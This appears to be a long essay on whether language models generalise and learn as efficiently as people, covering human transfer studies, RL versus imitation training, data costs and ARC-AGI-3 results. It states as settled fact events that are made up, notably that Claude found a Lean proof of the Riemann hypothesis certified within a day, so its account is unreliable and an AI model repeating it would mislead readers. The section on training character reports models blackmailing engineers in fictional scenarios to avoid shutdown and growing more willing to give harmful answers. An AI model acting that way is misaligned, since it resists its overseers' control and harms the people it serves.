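Sutskever claims that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that they beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but not at learning. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixed it but added a second bug, and when he asked it to fix that one, it brought back the first. He suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning around public tests, which would make test scores rise faster than usefulness.

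The example doesn't show that long practice makes people narrow. A student who does really well after 100 hours probably had unusual ability to begin with, so that student might have the better career even if the extra 9,900 hours did the other no harm. Measuring the effect of practice would require giving equally able students different amounts of it. Sutskever seems to accept that ability matters, since he credits the 100-hour student with an "it" factor that was there before the practice. His comparison therefore concerns an ability to learn that a person brings to any field, and isn't evidence that programming practice makes people better at other work.

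He also doubts that evolution explains this ability. People may have inherited a strong prior for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have provided one. Since people learn these subjects well too, he concludes that people may have a better way of learning. But a recent skill can draw on old abilities, as driving does, and a student of geometry uses a sense of space that evolved long before geometry.

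### How far practice carries in people

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on another. Near transfer occurs between similar tasks, such as driving two models of car, and far transfer occurs between dissimilar ones, such as chess and reading.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, found that even near transfer could be weak. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved at rectangles, but all but one improved less with other shapes of similar size. The exception had noticed that they tended to guess too low and corrected for it with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over only where two tasks share some element, such as that correction.

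Later experiments tested whether demanding activities improve children's general ability. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, which holds information in mind briefly. The table gives the effect on other mental abilities and schoolwork in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.

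| Training | All studies | Compared with children who did nothing extra | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column is the most informative because its comparison groups also started a new activity. Children may try harder on a test when they have started something new and expect it to help, and these groups have the same advantage. Compared with them, the benefit of music lessons was equivalent to less than half an IQ point. Near transfer was much larger. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against an active comparison group.

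Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of mental ability. Sala and Gobet think this is mainly because able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. The same kind of selection could explain Sutskever's 100-hour student.

*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports an average far-transfer effect of 0.12 in a larger analysis of 332 samples with nearly 22,000 participants. The effect fell to zero when the analysis used only active comparison groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The same seems to hold for older people with mild cognitive impairment. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reports an effect of 0.02 at least 12 weeks after training, though from only five trials.

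Researchers still dispute whether learning music improves other skills. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data and found a significant benefit. It argued that Sala and Gobet had left out near-transfer results for some studies but not others.

Schooling is more likely to raise general ability. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* combined data on more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of education, across all the broad abilities tested. A school year covers many subjects and lasts much longer than a typical course of chess lessons, so breadth and duration may both matter. School may also teach some of what intelligence tests contain.

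All these studies measured how well people performed a second task, but practice might help them *learn* the second task faster. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that their experiments could not detect this. For example, a child who took chess lessons might be no better at algebra on the first day but still master it in fewer weeks. Sutskever's claim is about learning, so the weakness of far transfer doesn't refute it. It does make it unlikely that the reason people learn new fields quickly is that skill at one demanding activity makes them better at everything else.

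One experiment with language models did separate the two effects. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher that knew the solutions. Its first attempts at coding problems were no better afterwards, but it made notably better use of feedback on them. The model had carried over its skill at learning from a teacher, but not its skill at solving problems. However, it would lose what it learned from the feedback when the conversation ended.

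### Training a language model on mathematics alone

Researchers can test transfer in a language model by training it on one subject and measuring its performance on others. They usually compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, attempt i receives the score

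$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average of the group and σ its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

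Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems in both ways. The imitation training used correct solutions from a larger model. The table shows average scores.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
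| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and factual accuracy | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

Both methods improved the model's performance at mathematics by similar amounts, but imitation more than halved the average on the everyday tasks in the last row. Imitation also lowered the coding score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on unrelated tasks. This makes sense because in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it already had some chance of writing, while imitation makes it adopt another model's style.

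In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems each, using only reinforcement learning but varying the subject. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
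|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics problems did, but practice on mathematics problems did little for its logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, and that any of the four kinds of practice helped the model use what it had already learned.

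Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 per cent, but the model scored only about 10 per cent before training. It must often have failed to give an answer in a usable form. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 per cent, still worse than guessing, so most of its nine-point gain could come from answering in a usable form more often.

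*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by using a school mathematics test on which the original model already answered in the right form and scored 83 per cent. After practice at finding counterexamples to mathematical statements, the model scored 88 per cent when trained with reinforcement learning and 82 per cent when trained by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a real gain, but only of five points, and the transfer was near, from one kind of mathematics to another.

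Transfer between other pairs of subjects is also uneven. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice on mathematics helped with code, but practice on code helped little with mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved models' performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Models needed open-ended requests and a scoring model to get better at open-ended writing, because an automatic answer-checker soon stopped helping.

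Learning a new subject can also weaken skill in an earlier one. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent. When the model learned mathematics before science, its science score ended at 40.8 per cent.

### Giving imitation a fairer chance

Results like those of Huan and colleagues gave rise to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is training by imitation and RL is reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the slogan to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues on a card game and navigation tasks. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the pattern it describes depends largely on how researchers carried out the imitation training.

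Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer by training the same 14-billion-parameter model on one pass through a set of mathematics solutions. With eight passes, scores in other subjects fell at first, then rose above their starting level. They also varied the training material, with these results.

| Material for imitation | Mathematics, % | Coding, % | Science, % |
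|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, with full reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics, final write-ups only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| An arithmetic game, with full reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The full reasoning included false starts and checks that the write-ups left out. Even reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved the model's coding and science. Ren and colleagues suggest the model had learned habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that wasn't working. Those habits would be the shared element that Thorndike and Woodworth thought transfer requires, like the correction one of their participants applied to every shape. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and mostly just wrote longer answers.

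*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual comparison with imitation gives reinforcement learning more to learn from. The model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem in reinforcement learning, but saw only one solution per problem in imitation. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation did less well. When imitation used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 *incorrect* solutions closed the remaining gap, perhaps because these still contained many correct steps.

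The best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation can evidently pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, but this result doesn't show that imitation could discover the same things without it.

Hou and colleagues also counted the methods used in the solutions and found that larger collections contained more of the rare ones. Models trained on these collections used the rare methods more often in other subjects. In that experiment, models needed more data to transfer more widely. But Ren and colleagues found that training on 2,500 examples eight times gave better transfer than training on 20,000 once, with coding scores of 51.7 and 45.4 per cent after the same number of training steps. Developers may therefore need some of their data only because they repeat examples too little.

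None of these experiments gives people and models the same test, so they can't confirm that models generalise "dramatically worse". At face value, a model that practises mathematics improves more at other subjects than a child who learns chess does. But the model has more room to improve than the child, because it starts with knowledge from pretraining that often doesn't appear in its answers.

### Training a model's character

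Training in one field can also have unwanted effects in another. Ren and colleagues found that their models became more willing to give harmful answers after learning to reason about mathematics, sometimes after reasoning that a request was "for educational purposes".

Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training on similar scenarios improved scores on that test but, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains, didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits. A less direct approach, training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, worked better. The model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents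 about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

A plausible explanation is that good advice comes with reasons, and a reason applies to more cases than a single example of correct behaviour. But documents about good behaviour don't always have this effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final training stages. In realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of text led to much the same behaviour.

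In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that only some methods produce behaviour that carries over widely. Developers can't yet count on behaviour trained in one context carrying over to others, and a high score on a test that resembles the training is weak evidence that it has.

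### Hundreds of experts for each skill

If models carried skills over as well as people do, companies should need few new examples to teach a trained model something new. Patel argues that they need a great many, citing the hundreds of experts they hire for each skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives examples from job advertisements by Mercor and Surge, which supply training data. The two companies want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to prepare market research. The experts write sample answers, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel contrasts this with mentoring, in which a junior researcher learns by looking at a senior colleague's code and hearing how the colleague thinks.

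Knoche's examples of in-context learning, such as new notations and unfamiliar programming interfaces, suggest that models can carry skills into new areas. A model also picks up a project's coding conventions within a session. It loses what it learned once the input is gone, but a user can save the lesson in a file and supply it each time, which works well for short lessons.

But these examples are mostly near transfer. A new notation usually gives new symbols to ideas the model learned in pretraining, and a new interface resembles thousands of others. Patel's experts are teaching something harder to write down, such as what makes a securities filing good enough to submit. The two sides also have different standards in mind. A model may produce a usable document from one example and still need thousands to produce one that a law firm would send out without checking.

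One way to settle this would be to give a model and a new employee the same style guide and ten finished documents, then have each write fifty more and compare the results.

### Whether low data efficiency limits what a model can do

A person has to learn every skill separately from everyone else, but a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. If adding a skill costs T, customers use it n times and each use costs r to run, then

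$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{T}{n} + r.$$

Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could only work on one project at a time. A model that learns this way can still be very profitable, because its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If expert examples and training cost 50 million dollars, for instance, that adds 5 cents to each of a billion uses.

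A model with low data efficiency can also go beyond what people have already done. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the training data contained no proof to copy. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

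The proof is strong evidence that a system can do original work without learning efficiently. It doesn't show that the system worked alone, or how quickly Claude could learn a field that was missing from its training. Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. It has a large literature to start from, and because a computer can check the answers, developers can generate as much practice as they can afford.

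The argument is much weaker for work where each attempt takes years to judge. Nobody can generate a million practice runs of setting up a school and keep the ones that turned out well. It is also weaker for skills that only a few people need. A skill that costs 50 million dollars and is used only a thousand times costs 50,000 dollars per use. Much of what an experienced employee knows is useful to only a few people, such as which supplier is usually late and why the accounts changed format in 2019. Employees pick this up as they work, but someone has to write it down for a model to learn it.

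Physical work is another exception for now. Patel says that companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations for robots, but that these are still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

Patel also excludes jobs in which people regularly face problems far from anything in the training data. He includes software engineering among these jobs. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, mostly because AI makes their work more valuable. A company can train a model on the common parts of a job, but the rest may require someone who can learn from a single case.

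According to Patel, AI companies plan to deal with such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a more data-efficient way to learn. Research on learning methods shares one of mathematics' advantages, because a program can score a small experiment within hours. But a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and large training runs are too expensive to repeat thousands of times for practice.

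## Solving unfamiliar puzzle games

The experiments on transfer gave people and models different tests, so they could not show which adapts better. The ARC-AGI tests give both the same unfamiliar puzzles, and the latest version counts every move a player makes.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the first of these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its priors and its experience. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

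$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{G}{P+E}$$

G is how hard it is to generalise from what the learner has seen to what the task requires, P is how much of the solution the learner already has, and E is how much relevant information the learner takes in while learning.

Suppose three learners master a game with a G of 12, in arbitrary units. Ana starts with a P of 2 and needs an E of 4, so her efficiency is 2. Ben starts with the same P but needs an E of 22, so his efficiency is 0.5. Cleo needs an E of only 2 but starts with a P of 22, so her efficiency is also 0.5. Cleo learns the game fastest only because she already knew most of it.

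Nobody can measure P for a person or a large network. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only knowledge almost everyone has. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on another hidden set in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

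Some of that progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a check on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained which digit stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. The Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, concluded that the training data contained plenty of ARC-AGI material. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results, which leaves the model little to work out during the test.

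### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. The Foundation published 25 of them and keeps the rest hidden. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes a move, and then sees what changed. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. An easy first level introduces the game, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

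The designers let the games rely on only a few kinds of prior knowledge. A player may need to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or green lights meaning "go". People therefore can't use much of the knowledge that helped them in the game Dubey and colleagues built, where they could easily tell that a key opened a door.

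An action is a turn that affects the game. Reasoning and any tools the model uses internally are free.

The Foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. In a 90-minute session, each person could try each game only once. The Foundation prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. A candidate game was kept only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished it.

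The Foundation summarises this as humans solving 100 per cent of the games, which is true of people collectively but not of a typical person. It has published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

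### How the score works

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where people take 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. With 20 actions it would score 25 per cent, and with 10 it would score 100 per cent. A model that takes fewer actions than people can score up to 115 per cent on a level, which helps to make up for levels where it took more, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100 per cent.

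Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. The Foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since finishing at that point would earn only 4 per cent of the level's score.

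At launch, the baseline h was the number of actions the second-best player needed for the level. The Foundation found that one lucky early choice could make this number unfairly low, so in April it switched to the median player. The April version of the launch report specifies the "upper median", while the September analysis of GPT-6 Astra says only "median". If four people finish a level in 10, 20, 30 and 40 actions, the second-best count is 20, the upper median is 30 and the ordinary median is 25. A model that takes 30 actions scores 44 per cent against the original baseline, 100 against the upper median and 69 against the ordinary one.

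That is a large difference for a single level, but scores rose by only about half a percentage point when the Foundation made the switch in April. The leading models could hardly finish any levels at the time, so how the Foundation timed them made little difference.

All three baselines leave out anyone who didn't finish the level. The people they include had little reason to save actions, because they were paid for finishing and pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than thinking about it. The median person could probably have used fewer actions if the Foundation had paid for efficiency instead.

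### From half a per cent to 99.9

The best model in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the hidden games. Finishing the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7 per cent of that game's score, so a model that did this in one game out of 13 and solved nothing else would score about 0.5 per cent overall. The scores are therefore low mostly because models fail to solve levels, rather than because they solve them slowly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent.

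The table gives later results on the hidden games. The scores in the last column come from a set-up that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up, % | Reasoning carried forward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
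| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

In the standard set-up, a model's private reasoning disappears after each move, and only the notes in its reply remain. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this held GPT-5.6 Sol back. It changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning from move to move, and another to condense long histories so that they still fitted in the model's input. The Decoder gives the resulting score as 38.3 per cent and compares it with Opus 5's 30.2. The two scores seem to come from different sets of games, because 38.3 is about three times Sol's earlier score on the public games (13.3), which matches the tripling in OpenAI's title, but nearly five times its score on the hidden ones.

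Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. The settings arguably also make the comparison with people fairer, because the human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the standard set-up and for one that let the model carry its state forward. Carrying state forward raised the score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent when it could do so with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the standard set-up. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 takes each number from a different set-up. In the standard set-up, the score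 rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7, which is still a very large gain for two months.

The Foundation also compared the numbers of actions directly. In a run at maximum effort with its reasoning carried forward, Astra scored 98.6 per cent overall and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer, so a somewhat stricter baseline would probably not have reversed the result.

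The Foundation says that before the launch it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, even once machines could finish the games. The launch report described highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation as still well out of reach. Astra's play instead looked closer to all or nothing. Once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as a person or fewer.

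Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording what objects did, where they were and which moves it planned next. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. With rules written this precisely, Astra could work out the effect of a move before making it, much as EMPA did. EMPA's designers had given it a language for describing games, but Astra made one up as it played. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so this was in-context learning.

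### Thinking that doesn't count as acting

Astra may need few actions because it does a great deal of calculation between them, which the score doesn't count. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about AlphaZero's millions of simulated games. The score doesn't count the thinking people do between moves either, but a person who spends seven minutes on a game can't search through very many possibilities.

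Astra's score of 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none" is only weak evidence against this objection. Astra could still write notes in its replies, and every word of them took a pass through a very large network. That run also cost $23,457, more than the $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9 per cent, so turning down the reasoning setting evidently didn't reduce the total amount of paid computation.

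A finished game cost roughly a tenth as much with people as with Astra. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set used for testing commercial models. The Foundation paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. People finish only 42 per cent of attempts at the public games, so each finished game cost about $35 including the bonus. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the real gap is probably smaller.

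The gap in energy is much larger. The Foundation estimates that a brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, assuming it runs on 20 watts. The price of running Astra also covers chips, buildings and profit, but even if electricity made up just 1 per cent of it, Astra would use about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain.

A learner can use a lot of money and energy and still be data-efficient. One that calculates for an hour before each move may be expensive, but it needs only a little contact with the game, which is what matters when a wrong move is dangerous or slow. The cost may also fall quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a program that scored 99 per cent on the public games for $400, or $16 a game. The score is self-reported, and anyone can prepare for the public games in advance, so it shows what is possible at that price rather than how a model would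 do on games it had never seen.

### Whether the models had practised

The hidden games are meant to be new to every player, so they are designed to differ from the public games and from each other. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

These precautions stop a model from memorising the games, but they don't stop a company from training it on thousands of similar games. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for more than five months when Astra came out, and what happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2 makes it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI trained Astra this way. The Foundation can't check, because it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. In Chollet's formula, such practice would move knowledge from E to P, so the model would need fewer actions without being a more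 efficient learner.

There is some evidence that a little preparation has limited benefits. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University used three public games to build software that helps models play. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another, bp35. Preparation had improved by the summer. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95 per cent on the public games, up from 13. So by July, a model that did badly in the standard set-up could already work out most of these games if external software organised the work. This makes it less likely that Astra's jump two months later came only from practising similar games.

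Claude Opus 5.5's high average on the invented text games of Li and colleagues also suggests that the ability isn't confined to coloured grids. The people in San Francisco had practised too, since many adults have played puzzle games for years. Without knowing what was in the training data, nobody can say how much of the result is due to practice. To find out, an outside group could build a set of games on quite different principles, keep even the format secret, and test an existing model on it once.

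### Efficiency in training and efficiency in adapting

Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. OpenAI has not published how much text it used to develop Astra, but it was surely far more than a person ever encounters. A trained model can therefore be as data-efficient as a person when learning something new, even though its original training was far less data-efficient.

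This is the best evidence so far for Knoche's view that the gap can vanish when human learning is compared with in-context learning. It also counts against Sutskever's claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", at least for games like these. But Byrnes's objection to in-context learning concerned subjects that take weeks to learn, in which each idea depends on the last, and people spent less than ten minutes on most attempts at a game. Later levels build on earlier ones, but only over a few hundred moves. People also remember a game after finishing it, while Astra loses what it learned once the notes and the reasoning leave its input.

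Other researchers use the older ARC-AGI puzzles to study training efficiency. Isaac Liao and colleagues built CompressARC, a network that starts from random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description captures the rule. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solves about 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

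Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples (but not the answers) from the test puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model trained from scratch may still have used a lot of data, since its makers can generate extra puzzles.

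Vakde excludes large language models and methods that use many generated puzzles when judging data efficiency. That makes sense for measuring how much a network can learn from a thousand examples, but less sense for comparing networks with people, because an adult seeing an ARC-AGI puzzle for the first time has already spent decades watching objects move and shapes fit together. The fairest comparison would be with a network that had learned from about as much experience as an adult has before playing the games. No such network has come close to Astra's score.

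### Worlds with exact rules

The Foundation describes its test's format as tightly bounded and the games as deterministic, with fixed goals. Because the same move in the same situation always has the same result, one clear observation can be enough to learn what a key does, and a correct rule stays correct for the rest of the game. Astra's precise notes are well suited to these conditions. They would help much less with a colleague whose mood changes from day to day, or at a junction where a driver has to guess whether a cyclist has seen the car.

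The turn-based format probably also helps the models. General-purpose models have done less well at Atari games, which demand quick and accurate timing. In ARC-AGI-3, people and models can in principle think for as long as they like between moves, but people play in a 90-minute session and may get bored.

The test also doesn't measure how well a model would do at other things it hadn't been trained for. The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and one kind of puzzle game is a small sample of those skills. At the launch, the Foundation said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In September it called Astra's result meaningful progress and repeated that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

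Open-source programs have improved too. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58 per cent by training a small network to find moves that changed the screen. In December 2026, the same team won the full competition with 72.56 per cent, on different games and without connecting to any company's model. Faisal reports that the Foundation now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

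## Honeybees and image classifiers

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used animal brains as a yardstick to forecast when far more capable AI models would arrive. She argued that a network that does about as much calculation as an animal's brain should be roughly as capable as the animal. One of her examples was the honeybee, because image-recognition networks used about as much compute as a bee's brain and seemed to see about as well. If the match also holds for bigger brains, a network that computes as much as a human brain might be able to do what people do.

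Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes another of her comparisons, in which a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft had about as much compute as a bee and seemed about as impressive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asks what the program was supposed to be impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Such comparisons need a task that both the animal and the network can do, and a way to express brain activity in floating-point operations.

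### How much a brain computes

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. An estimate of a brain's compute is really an estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to do what the brain does at the same speed, if somebody had the right software. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, produced such an estimate in 2020. The main part of it multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{synapses} \times \text{firings per second} \times \text{FLOP per firing}$$

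A human brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, and imitating one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. The lowest and highest values give

$$10^{14}\times 0.1\times 1 = 10^{13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15}\times 1\times 100 = 10^{17}$$

FLOP a second, which is Carlsmith's range. Cotra used 10<sup>15</sup> as her central figure.

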